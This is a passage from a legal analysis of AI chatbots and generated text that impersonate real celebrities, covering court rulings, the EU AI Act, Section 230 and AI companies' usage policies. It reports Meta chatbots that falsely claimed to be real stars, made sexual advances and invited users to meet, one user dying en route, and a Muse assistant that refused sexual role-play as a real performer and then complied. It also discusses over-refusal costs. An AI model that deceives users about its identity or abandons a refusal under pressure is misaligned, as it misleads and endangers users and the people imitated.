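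Justice Sanjeev Narula found that Shroff had a prima facie case, meaning one that looks sound before the evidence has been tested. According to Magzter's *Delhi HC Bans Unauthorised Use of Jackie Shroff's Name*, the chatbot company was among those that appeared to be exploiting his personality and publicity rights. The judge granted a temporary injunction barring it from using his name, image, voice or likeness without his consent. Verdictum's *Delhi HC Grants Ex-parte Injunction, Protects Jackie Shroff's Personality Rights* reports that he also told two government departments to have internet providers block a list of infringing links. Blocking is a powerful remedy against an operator abroad who ignores the court.

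Narula's injunction left out one YouTuber, who had compiled clips from Shroff's real interviews and added sunglasses, a gold chain and the caption "Thug Life". Shroff's lawyers called the video derogatory, but the judge thought it could be seen as a tribute to his assertive manner. The clips showed things Shroff had really said, edited for humour, whereas a chatbot generates new sentences.

Narula's reasoning in the Shroff case is closer to an American right of publicity than to the Soraya decision. He relied on an earlier Delhi case about using a celebrity's personality for unearned commercial gain, and stressed that the defendants profited from Shroff's fame. A celebrity would therefore find it harder to win a case against a free chatbot in Delhi than in Germany. But Indian celebrities also base their personality rights on the constitutional right to privacy, which could allow a court to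 protect them even when no one profits.

Other celebrities have followed Shroff. Guru Legal describes an order for the podcaster Raj Shamani that included injunctions against fake chatbots. In August 2026 the actress Khushi Kapoor complained about JanitorAI, an American company whose users can build their own chatbots. According to the Delhi High Court's *Khushi Kapoor v. Ashok Kumar/John Doe & Ors* (2026), she says several of these chatbots present themselves as her and their replies are often obscene. Her complaint covers both the text they generate and the use of her name and likeness.

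These temporary orders are weak evidence of where Indian law will settle. A judge who grants one often hears only from the celebrity, and a small company may take its chatbot down without contesting the case. That may be enough for the celebrity, since the chatbot is gone within days.

English law does not recognise a general personality right. The singer Rihanna stopped the retailer Topshop from selling a T-shirt with her photograph on it, in a case that ended in 2015, but she had to show that shoppers were likely to think she had approved it. Singapore has largely followed English law on this, so Mackenyu would have had little to rely on there against Esquire Singapore's labelled interview.

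### The duty to label under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act protects readers but gives the person named no right to compensation. It puts different duties on the provider and the "deployer", meaning anyone who uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The fan in version A is not a deployer, so they have no duty to label the diary.

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose this clearly by the time readers first see the text. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act's separate rule on deepfakes has no such exception, but it covers only images, audio and video.

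The magazine in version B probably has no duty under Article 50 to print its label. An actress's mealtimes may not be a matter of public interest, though the advice implied by an eighteen-hour fast might be. Even if the diary does concern a matter of public interest, an editor has presumably read it and the publisher takes responsibility for it, so the exception applies. The editor doesn't have to ask Venning whether any of it is true. Removing the label would, however, leave the magazine much more exposed to a claim under German law.

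The exception gives an even stranger result for the Schumacher interview. A disclosure at the end of the article would come too late under Article 50. But Die Aktuelle could argue that it had no duty to disclose anything, because Hoffmann, a professional editor, had decided to print the piece and Funke was responsible for the magazine. A regulator might answer that a review that lets through a fake interview with a brain-injured man is no real review. But the test in the Act is whether somebody reviewed the text, and Hoffmann deliberately chose to publish it.

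The exception makes more sense for ordinary journalism. If a reporter uses a model to draft a story about a budget and an editor checks it, readers can hold the newspaper responsible for mistakes, and a label would add little. The exception works badly for first-person text because readers most need to know whether the named person said the words, and they can't learn that from an editor's approval.

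Article 50 is more useful against version D. A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A chatbot that tells a fan it really is Clara Venning does the opposite. The company behind it could meet this duty by adding a clear notice, even if the chatbot kept making up details about her lunches.

The sales page in version C is mainly advertising, so the duty to label public-interest text probably doesn't apply to it. The supplement company would instead face the EU's older ban on misleading commercial practices, which covers false suggestions that someone has approved a product.

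The duties to label published text and to identify chatbots have both applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. That duty began on the same date for new systems, but an amendment passed in the summer of 2026 gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The mark is easy to lose in text. Information stored in a file disappears when someone copies the words into another page. A statistical watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's choice of words, survives copying but not thorough rewriting. Software also needs a fair amount of text to find a watermark, so one may be hard to detect in Venning's diary, which is just over sixty words long.

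A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. Venning can complain to the national authority, but she would receive none of the money.

Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated text and hidden ones in the file, and people who post such text have to declare it. A case in a Beijing court shows how enforcing a labelling rule can go wrong. A platform with its own rule decided that a user's 200-word post about learning to drive was unlabelled AI text, hid it and suspended him for a day. He said he had written it himself. The court ordered the platform to restore the post because the platform couldn't explain how its software had reached that conclusion, and because someone who types an answer on the spot has no drafts to show as proof.

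### Denmark's proposal

Denmark has proposed to protect people from AI imitations through its Copyright Act. The government published a draft in July 2025 and planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026, but it is unclear whether parliament has passed it. The draft would forbid making available to the public, without consent, realistic digitally generated imitations of another person's physical characteristics, such as their face or voice. It would protect everybody, not just celebrities, until 50 years after their death. Satire and parody would generally remain legal.

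The draft would improve on the American right of publicity by applying even if nobody made money from the imitation. A second rule would protect performers against realistic digital imitations of their performances. But like most American replica laws, the draft would not cover a typed diary, which imitates neither a physical characteristic nor a performance.

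## Who can be held liable: the user, the publisher or the AI company

Clara Venning has to decide whom to sue before she can use any of these laws. Someone who forges a diary by hand both chooses the victim and writes the words. When a language model writes the diary, one party may choose the name, another may supply the software, and others may spread the text or make money from it.

| Version | Who chose her name | What wrote the words | Who spread them | Who profited |
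|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: private request | The fan | The provider's model | Nobody | The provider, if the fan pays |
| B: labelled magazine page | The magazine | The provider's model | The magazine | The magazine and perhaps the provider |
| C: sales page | The supplement company | The provider's model | The supplement company | The supplement company and perhaps the provider |
| D: persona chatbot | The operator | The provider's model, on the operator's instructions | The operator | The operator, if it charges, and perhaps the provider |

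The magazine and the supplement company are the easiest defendants to identify. Each chose Venning, published the diary and stood to gain from it, so neither can simply blame the software. In Version A, Venning has no obvious defendant, because only the fan who asked for the diary has seen it.

The operator in version D could be a company with its own model, a start-up that pays to use someone else's, or a hobbyist who typed Venning's name into a site that hosts personas. A Meta employee made some of the celebrity chatbots on Meta's apps. Several parties can be liable for the same text, so the provider can still be liable when the operator is sued.

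### Section 230 and text that a model composes

Under Section 230, no provider or user of an online service is treated as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a stranger posts a diary forged in Venning's name on a social network, Venning can sue the stranger for defamation but not the network. A fan who merely shares the post has the same protection as the network.

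Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", so a text can have more than one. If a court decides that an AI company helped to create the diary, the company loses Section 230's protection even though a user asked for the diary. The magazine in version B might argue that the AI company was the "other" provider and that the magazine only passed the diary on. That argument would probably fail because the magazine commissioned the text, and Section 230 doesn't cover its print edition.

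AI companies can argue that a model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to a prompt that someone else typed. The lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that he expects courts to keep extending Section 230 as far as possible, and that some courts have protected companies whose algorithms are "content neutral". Reason, a libertarian magazine, sets out the opposite view, that the chatbot is the speaker. Krista Baughman, who represents Robby Starbuck against Google, argues in the Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* that the recombination argument should fail if the false information didn't exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it. She cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also build sentences from words they already know and are still liable for libel.

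Baughman is defending a client, but her argument fits the Venning diary well. Venning has never discussed her diet, so the model did not copy the eighteen-hour fast from a website. The argument would be weaker if it had.

The leading defamation cases haven't settled whether Section 230 protects AI companies. Google asked Judge Adams to dismiss Starbuck's suit on the grounds of damages, publication and actual malice, but not Section 230. The Georgia court decided the Walters case without relying on Section 230. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts in recent rulings as more reluctant to apply the law to generative AI, at least at the start of a case. In Germany, a Munich court has treated Google's AI search summaries as the company's own words, according to Techdirt's *liability* coverage.

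### Two rulings about fake advertisements

The most useful American rulings concern fraud on Facebook and Instagram. Investors who lost money on a Chinese penny stock sued Meta over advertisements that drew them into the scheme. Tushnet's blog post *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) describes one ad in which the television investor Kevin O'Leary seemed to promote a private group for stock tips. In another, Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist, appeared to offer training with daily returns of 30% to 40%.

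Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool uses generative AI to write new versions of advertisers' ads. A Reuters journalist tested it by asking for an ad about earning 10% a week. The tool added lines of its own, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system".

On 24 March 2026, in Bouck v. Meta, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the investors' case on Section 230 grounds. Courts in California ask whether a service "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal. Meta said its tools were neutral, but Seeborg replied that a service may arrange what users provide but may not create the information itself. The investors had plausibly alleged that Meta's software wrote some of the false statements.

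The judge dismissed Suddeth v. Meta on the same day. The plaintiffs in that case had complained that Meta's algorithms spread similar advertisements. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) quotes the judge's reason, which was that the scammers alone had made "the choice to use Plaintiffs' likeness" and to present them as endorsing the investments.

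Together, the rulings suggest that Venning's chances against a provider depend on her claim. A defamation claim would rest on the line about fasting, a falsehood that the model supplied, as in Bouck. If she sued over the use of her name instead, the provider could argue that the user supplied it, as the scammers did in Suddeth. She could answer that a first-person diary uses her identity in every sentence and that the model wrote those sentences, but neither ruling decides whether that argument would succeed.

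The Bouck investors got past Section 230, but Seeborg dismissed their case in June because, if Meta had helped to write the false statements, the suit was really about misstatements that led people to buy shares. A federal securities law bars many state-law suits of that kind. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. That law wouldn't stop Venning, because Verdalin is not a share. But Goldman sees a familiar pattern in which the argument that overcomes Section 230 then defeats the claim, and Venning could face a version of it. Even if she persuaded a court that the provider helped to write her diary, she would still have to prove actual malice by a company whose staff had never seen it.

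Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites Ryan v. X (2024), in which a California judge held that a platform doesn't lose its protection from liability by using generative AI to moderate posts. A site that uses AI to find and remove unauthorised Venning chatbots should therefore not lose its protection by doing so.

Technology companies also want courts to protect tools. In August, CCIA (2026), a trade association, supported Google in a California case over advertisements created by Google's users. It argued that Section 230 covers companies that offer neutral tools, including advertising tools. This argument is more persuasive for a tool that lays out a customer's own words than for one that writes new text.

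Section 230 has also become less useful to the companies it protects. In the same month the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the law is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *section 230* coverage, objects that the law's real value was in ending bad cases early. For a small site that hosts personas, the cost of a long case may matter more than the verdict. Congress could settle whether the law covers AI output, but a bill by Senator Josh Hawley to deny AI companies immunity failed when Ted Cruz objected, according to Fortune.

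### Whether the statute blocks publicity claims

Section 230 has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". The exception matters most for a platform that carries someone else's text, because Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for text it wrote itself. Copyright and trademark law plainly qualify. The right of publicity is harder to classify, because people license it like property but courts developed it partly from privacy law.

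In Perfect 10 v. CCBill (2007), a publisher of adult photographs sued companies that provided services to websites it accused of using stolen pictures. The Ninth Circuit read "intellectual property" in Section 230 to mean only federal intellectual property, so the statute blocked the publisher's publicity claim under state law. Vanderhorst's *Why Is Zuckerberg Using My Image In Dating Apps?* quotes the court's worry that state laws are "by no means uniform". If every state's law applied, a website could lose protection in one state for content that was lawful in another.

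The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster, discovered that advertisers were using a picture of her from a convenience store's security camera. The advertisements were for erectile dysfunction drugs and dating websites, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Third Circuit Holds that Newscaster’s Right of Publicity Claim can Proceed*. Eric Goldman explains in his blog post *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Publicity Rights Claims* (2021) that the appeal concerned the advertisement for FirstMet, a dating app that had advertised on Facebook.

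A divided Third Circuit let Hepp sue Facebook under Pennsylvania's publicity statute. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Third Circuit Finds No Section 230 Immunity from State Right of Publicity* summarises the court's reasons. Section 230's exception for intellectual property law doesn't mention federal law, and other parts of the section show that Congress knew how to exclude state law when it wanted to. Facebook argued that Section 230 was meant to preserve a free market, but the court thought state property rights could help markets too. It also noted that Facebook had offered no evidence that differing state laws caused trouble.

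The third reason depends on what Facebook proved, so another company could do better. The argument from the text is harder to answer, because "any law" would be a strange way to write "any federal law".

Suppose the supplement company in version C runs the diary as an advertisement on a social network, and Venning sues the network. Because of the split, a federal court in Philadelphia could hear a publicity claim under Pennsylvania law, but one in Los Angeles would have to reject a claim under California law, even though that law is broader. The outcome in New York is uncertain because a federal judge there held in Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre (2023) that sections 50 and 51 protect privacy, not intellectual property, so the exception didn't apply.

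A false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act should survive in all three places, because it is federal and closely related to trademark law. Defamation isn't intellectual property in any of them. Julia Angwin's case against Superhuman may avoid the problem, because she says the company itself chose the experts and displayed the advice.

### What carries over from Lehrman v. Lovo

Lovo sells software that reads text aloud in synthetic voices. According to the Southern District of New York's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), people working for the company hired the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage through a freelance website, for $1,200 and $400 respectively, and promised to keep the recordings internal. The actors allege that Lovo then cloned their voices and offered them to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". They found out when they heard what seemed to be Lehrman's voice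 on a podcast.

On 10 July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken allowed the actors' claims under New York's sections 50 and 51, and their contract and consumer protection claims, to proceed, but dismissed their Lanham Act claims. Lovo had argued that New York's newer law on digital replicas of the dead implied that the living had no such protection. Oetken disagreed, reasoning that general words in a statute should be applied to new technology. Venning wouldn't need that argument for a written diary, because the statute already includes the word "name".

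Oetken's reasoning on time limits would help her more. A claim under section 51 normally expires a year after the first publication. But Lovo's software could keep producing recordings in the same voice, and Oetken thought each new one could plausibly restart the one-year period. A persona chatbot writes new text for every fan, so its operator would struggle to defeat a claim by showing that the first conversation took place more than a year ago.

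Oetken also said that Lovo's subscribers could be liable under sections 50 and 51. Lovo had promised them full commercial rights to what they made, although the actors hadn't consented. By the same reasoning, the supplement company in version C couldn't defend itself by showing that its AI provider had granted it all rights in the diary. If the provider had promised that the diary was safe to use in advertising, it might also have misled the company.

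The invented names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman" didn't protect Lovo, because the statute covers a person's voice and Lovo had allegedly copied the voices in full. This reasoning doesn't extend to writing, because the statute doesn't mention written style and Oetken distinguished earlier cases in which a fictional character merely shared some traits with a real person. An operator who renamed the Venning chatbot but kept its manner would probably avoid liability.

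The Lanham Act claims failed because the actors' voices were the product being sold and did not indicate who had made it. Oetken relied on a case about a calendar in which pictures of the baseball player Babe Ruth were seen as part of the contents rather than a sign of who had produced or endorsed it. The operator in version D could argue that "Clara Venning" likewise describes what the chatbot imitates. Venning could reply that Oetken treated defendants who pretend to be a celebrity differently, and the chatbot says it is her. Her claim is easier in version C because the company uses her name to sell capsules.

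The ruling is a weaker guide to whether a company that supplies a general model is liable. Lovo allegedly picked these two actors, built their clones and used the voices in its own marketing. A provider whose model writes as Venning only when a fan asks has done none of these things. Lovo also raised no First Amendment defence, which a provider of written text almost certainly would.

### The FTC's order against Rytr

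The maker of a tool can also be liable under consumer law. Courts have long held that a company breaks the ban on deceptive practices if it gives others the means to deceive the public. In September 2024 the FTC applied this theory to Rytr, whose AI writing assistant had a feature for testimonials and reviews.

The FTC's complaint against Rytr said that customers could generate unlimited reviews from limited, generic input, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The detail in a review therefore came largely from the software. Some customers had produced hundreds or even thousands of reviews, though an honest customer needs only one per product. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) quotes the agency's view that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order in December 2024 banned it from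 offering a service that generates reviews or testimonials.

A year later the Commission, which then had only two members, both Republicans, set the order aside. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported the reversal on 22 December. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepts that a supplier can be liable for the means of deception in at least three situations:

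- It supplies deceptive marketing material to sellers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive.

The Commission found that the complaint against Rytr described none of these. The complaint didn't allege that Rytr itself had made deceptive marketing material. The feature had an honest use, since a real customer could edit a generated draft. Large numbers of generated reviews didn't prove that Rytr knew what customers did with them, or that anybody had published one. The Commission also repeated an argument from a dissent by its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, that the same theory would make the makers of pencils, paper and typewriters liable.

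The missing evidence was a serious weakness in the 2024 case. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil doesn't invent a customer's experience with a product. The Commission treated the generated reviews as the work of the users who requested them, whereas Seeborg, three months later, was willing to treat generated advertising copy as Meta's. They applied different statutes, so courts can follow both, but an AI company will prefer the Commission's description.

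The Commission's reasoning would protect the provider of a general model that once wrote a diary for the supplement company. It would still allow a case against the operator in version D, because a chatbot set up to tell fans that it is Venning could count as inherently deceptive. A provider might also have reason to know of the deception if one customer ordered testimonials for the same capsules in the names of fifty actresses.

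### How far the provider should answer

One proposal is to hold the provider of a general model liable only when the provider itself offers the persona, because it has then chosen the name and used it to attract customers, as Lovo and Superhuman allegedly did. In other cases the user chooses the name, and the provider often can't tell whether the request is legitimate. Venning's assistant, a novelist and a supplement seller could all type the same prompt. The assistant would show the draft to Venning, the novelist would publish it as fiction, and only the seller would present it as her real words. If the provider were liable in all three cases, it would have good reason to refuse all three requests.

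However, the provider may be best placed to prevent the harm, which would make it what lawyers call the least-cost avoider. It can change the model's behaviour for everyone at once, while Venning would have to find each user separately. The seller may also be anonymous, abroad or bankrupt.

This reply is right only about some versions. A company that runs a persona service can see the conversation in which the chatbot claims to be Venning, and can stop the chatbot from making that claim without preventing much honest use. It can't see the supplement company's website, and it doesn't control whether the magazine keeps its label. To prevent those harms, it would have to refuse to write the diary for anyone, including the novelist.

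The provider's knowledge should also matter. In Bouck, Seeborg accepted that general awareness of fraud on a platform isn't knowledge of a particular fraud. But he thought the advertisements were so absurd that a jury could find that Meta knew about them once they had passed its review, even though the review was automated. He also suggested that Meta might have known as soon as a scammer asked its tool for the advertisement. Tushnet objects that this punishes Meta for having automated review instead of none, and Goldman thinks Seeborg should have considered more carefully when a machine "knows" something.

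A request for an actress's food diary isn't absurd, so Seeborg's theory would rarely apply to it. A complaint from Venning would be much better evidence, and Starbuck's letters may prove to be similar evidence against Google. A hosting site that received a complaint would still have to check that it was genuine and that the chatbot wasn't an obvious parody, but it could stop the chatbot from claiming to be her in the meantime.

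It is harder to determine whether sites that recommend personas are liable. The Beijing court held the bookkeeping app responsible partly because it had organised and promoted the companions its users made. An American court that followed Suddeth might treat the recommendation as a neutral tool and find that Section 230 bars claims over it, while still holding the site responsible for sentences its own model wrote. The site would then be liable for messages in which the false Venning told a fan to fast, but not for recommending the persona to her.

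## What AI companies and platforms forbid, and how far they enforce it

Clara Venning may be able to get a chatbot that impersonates her removed without suing, because most AI companies forbid impersonation in their terms of use. These rules can apply even where the law doesn't, such as when a free chatbot attributes only pleasant things to her. But because the rules are contracts between a company and its customers, Venning can report a violation but usually can't sue over it, and the company decides whether to act.

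### Consent, deception or a label

Companies differ on which imitations they forbid, and Google's rule is one of the more permissive. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, bans impersonating a person, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". An impersonation breaks the rule only if it is both undisclosed and meant to deceive, so a clear label is enough to comply. The policy doesn't mention parody, but Google may make exceptions for artistic, educational, documentary and scientific work.

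Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, also ties its ban on impersonation to deception. Users may not impersonate real people "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin". The policy exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". Unlabelled deadpan satire falls outside that exemption, though its writer could still argue that they meant to amuse people, not mislead them.

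The new version also has a section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The section covers commercial as well as political deception, including fake reviews. For example, a supplement seller would violate it by having Claude write testimonials in the names of fifty actresses.

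OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, list "impersonation" beside fraud and scams without defining it. Another clause forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That clause doesn't require intent to deceive, but its examples are a photorealistic image and a voice, so it is unclear whether putting a celebrity's name on a diary counts as using their likeness. The policies have no exemption for parody, although an obvious joke shouldn't confuse anyone. They also ban promoting disordered eating, which protects readers whether or not the celebrity approved the text.

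The acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026), which covers xAI's chatbot Grok, took effect on 14 August. It bans "deceptively impersonating a real person" and fabricating endorsements. It also uses several legal tests of harm, forbidding users to defame people, violate their publicity rights or portray them in a false light. The false light ban applies even in American states that don't recognise such claims. The policy has no exemption for parody.

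By 2025 Microsoft's general services agreement forbade misleading activity such as impersonating someone else. Its code of conduct for businesses that build on its AI services required a person's explicit consent before a chatbot could take on their persona.

Character.AI's rule is also based on consent. ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines* reproduces the rule, which forbids using someone's name, likeness or persona "without permission or outside of permissible contexts". The clause doesn't define those contexts, so a user who wants to make a satirical chatbot can't tell from it whether parody is allowed.

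A consent test protects celebrities better, but it restricts satire because most satirists wouldn't get permission. Jerry Falwell, for example, would never have agreed to Hustler's mock interview. A deception test allows satire but does little for someone like Mackenyu, because Esquire Singapore labelled every answer it generated for him. The magazine used Claude and Copilot, before Anthropic's current policy took effect.

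### The five versions under these rules

The table covers only the rules on impersonation. A diary that complies with them could still break another rule, such as OpenAI's ban on promoting disordered eating.

| Company | A: private request | B: labelled magazine page | C: sales page | D: chatbot that says it is Venning | E: no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably allowed | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
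| Anthropic | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Google | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| xAI | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Microsoft | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Meta (chatbot-building tool) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden, though Meta has accepted a parody label | Not covered |
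| Character.AI | Forbidden unless the context is permissible | Forbidden unless the context is permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

Version D, a free chatbot that claims to be Venning, may be legal in much of the United States, but it breaks every one of these companies' rules. If Version E's website says that a real but anonymous actress wrote the diary, it violates Anthropic's ban on fake personas and Google's ban on passing off generated text as human work.

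To enforce their rules, Google looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers, and Anthropic can limit or close an account. But a provider sees the customer's request but not what the customer does with the result. The supplement company in version C, for example, could request the diary and then publish it on a sales page that the provider never sees.

OpenAI passes much of the responsibility to its customers. Its *Service terms* make people who build custom versions of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for the content, including output based on it. The terms bind OpenAI and the builder, but Venning never agreed to them and could still try to sue both.

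Technical blocks work better when software can recognise the forbidden result. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes people using Grok to make sexualised images of women without their consent, although xAI had said it would suspend users who did so. In January 2026 the company added measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Software can learn to recognise revealing clothing in a picture, but it cannot determine from the text of an actress's food diary whether she approved it.

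### Meta's celebrity chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported that dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp had answered as celebrities without their permission, including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* carries the full story.

Reuters tested the chatbots for several weeks. The chatbots often insisted that they were the real stars, routinely made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet them. Chatbots of adult celebrities produced intimate pictures of the people they imitated. Meta had also let users publish chatbots of child stars.

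Users had made many of the chatbots with Meta's own tool. According to Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), the tool automatically filled in some information about each new character, so Meta's part went beyond hosting. Reuters also found that a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three of the celebrity chatbots, including two Swift "parodies" that invited the tester to the singer's Nashville home and her tour bus. The employee had also imitated the racing driver Lewis Hamilton.

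Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the employee had made her chatbots for product testing. Users had interacted with them more than 10 million times, far more than a product test would need. That figure counts interactions, not people, and includes her other chatbots, some of which did not imitate anyone famous.

Stone said Meta's rules forbid "direct impersonation" but allow celebrity characters if the company has labelled them as parodies. Many had such a label, but some didn't. He blamed the pictures of celebrities in lingerie on a failure to enforce Meta's policies, and said its tools should not have made any pictures of child celebrities. Shortly before Reuters published the story, Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots, including some that had parody labels and so, by Stone's account, followed the rules. He declined to comment on the removals.

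The parody label is a poor defence for these chatbots. The parody of Amanda Chantal Bacon's food diary was funny because it exaggerated, for example by having her eat a bouquet of tulips for dinner. A chatbot that flirts as Taylor Swift doesn't exaggerate or comment on anything, and its claim to be her contradicts the label. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that California's exception for entirely new work didn't seem to apply, because the chatbots simply used the stars' images.

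Meta's written rule appears to have been stricter than the one Stone described, although in practice Meta accepted a label instead of consent. ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler, Jesus* summarises an NBC News report that Meta banned characters based on real people without their consent, and on anyone who had died within the past 100 years. NBC found two dozen characters that broke the company's rules, although Meta claimed to review characters before release.

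Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA warned that a chatbot claiming to be a star could encourage stalkers. Users can also be in danger. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems died after a fall while travelling to meet a Meta chatbot that had invited him to New York. The chatbot was a variant of a persona that Meta had developed with the influencer Kendall Jenner. Her agreement to the original persona did not protect him, because he was misled by an invitation from someone who did not exist.

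Meta's first changes were mainly for young users. It said it would limit teenagers to a select group of AI characters, according to PC Gamer. Stone also said Meta was revising its internal guidelines, which had allowed romantic conversations with children.

In July 2026 Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, that by default let people make pictures from public Instagram accounts. *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAG-AFTRA, actors and the talent agency CAA objected, and that Meta withdrew the feature after three days. *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026) quotes Meta's admission that it had "missed the mark".

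Meta responded quickly to demands from Hollywood's largest agencies and unions, but the adult performer Vanniall has much less influence. *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026) reports that when Vanniall tested Meta's Muse assistant that autumn, it at first refused to role-play sexually as her and then did so. Meta doesn't appear to have said publicly whether a parody label still makes a celebrity chatbot acceptable.

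### Sites that host personas

Character.AI depends on personas more than Meta does, and its penalties range from removing content to permanently banning users, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The company has sometimes removed characters in bulk. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* reports that Character.AI deleted popular characters from Warner Bros. franchises such as *Harry Potter*, and later restricted recognisable characters and figures more generally, perhaps to limit its legal liability.

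Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, so it is uncertain who will enforce its rules. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The coalition put the number of monthly users at more than 20 million. A buyer could tighten the rule on impersonation, drop it or leave nobody in charge of enforcing it.

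Other sites have different rules. Cantina's *Community Guidelines and Policies* require express consent to impersonate a real person but allow parody and satire, with conditions on how the maker presents the chatbot. JanitorAI, which the actress Khushi Kapoor is suing in Delhi, permits characters based on widely recognised celebrities but forbids ones based on influencers, streamers, sex workers and private individuals.

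JanitorAI's distinction makes some sense, since film stars have lawyers and are used to being imitated, while a streamer may face a few obsessive fans alone. But it leaves the people whose names most readers recognise unprotected. It also doesn't address whether the chatbot may claim to be the real person, which matters more to a fan than how famous that person is.

### Books under a real writer's name

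Amazon has had a similar problem with whole books. In August 2023 the publishing commentator Jane Friedman found about half a dozen books on sale there under her name that she hadn't written. She suspected that a language model had written them. Amazon first asked whether she had registered her name as a trademark, which she hadn't. It removed the books only after her complaint spread widely online.

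A retailer has some reason to be cautious, because two writers can share a name and Amazon allows pen names. Amazon's test is whether a book's listing misleads customers. A parody memoir of Venning could presumably pass if the cover made clear that it was a parody, but one that named her as the author and looked genuine should fail.

In September 2023 Amazon began requiring users of its self-publishing service to declare AI-generated text, and soon limited them to three new titles a day. One account could still publish more than a thousand books a year. Shoppers don't see the declaration, and neither it nor an AI detector would show them whether the named author approved the text.

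### Whether models refuse

To stop a model from writing a diary in a celebrity's name, the developer has to either train the model to refuse the request or add a filter that blocks it, because a ban in the terms of use doesn't control what the model writes. No published test appears to measure how often 2026 models refuse to write everyday first-person text in a celebrity's name.

Older safety tests are only a rough guide to how models handle impersonation. AIR-Bench, from 2024, has 5,694 prompts across 314 risk categories, or about 18 per category, and impersonation is a very small part of it. It also counts refusal as the right response to every prompt, so a model that refused to help any novelist write a scene with a real person in it would lose no points.

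Studies of how well models imitate people suggest that refusals have been uncommon. The experiments by Herbold and colleagues and by Li and colleagues would have been very difficult if GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 had often refused to answer as real people. But the researchers weren't testing refusals, and both models are old.

The evidence on current products is anecdotal. In November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked several chatbots whether they were human. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, quotes a Character.AI version of Oscar Wilde replying, "I am quite human, I assure you". A chatbot on another service, Nastia, said it was not quite human. Hardly anyone will believe the first answer, because Wilde died in 1900, but a fan might believe the same answer from a chatbot of a living actress.

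A useful test would give each model the same diary request for an honest purpose and for a deceptive one, then count how often it refused the first or fulfilled the second. It would also continue the conversation after a refusal, because Muse's first refusal poorly predicted what it did later. Even a low rate of mistaken refusals could affect many messages. ChatGPT handled roughly 72 million messages a week for games and role-play in mid-2025, so a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of them would have blocked about 720,000 a week.

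### What each safeguard prevents and what it costs

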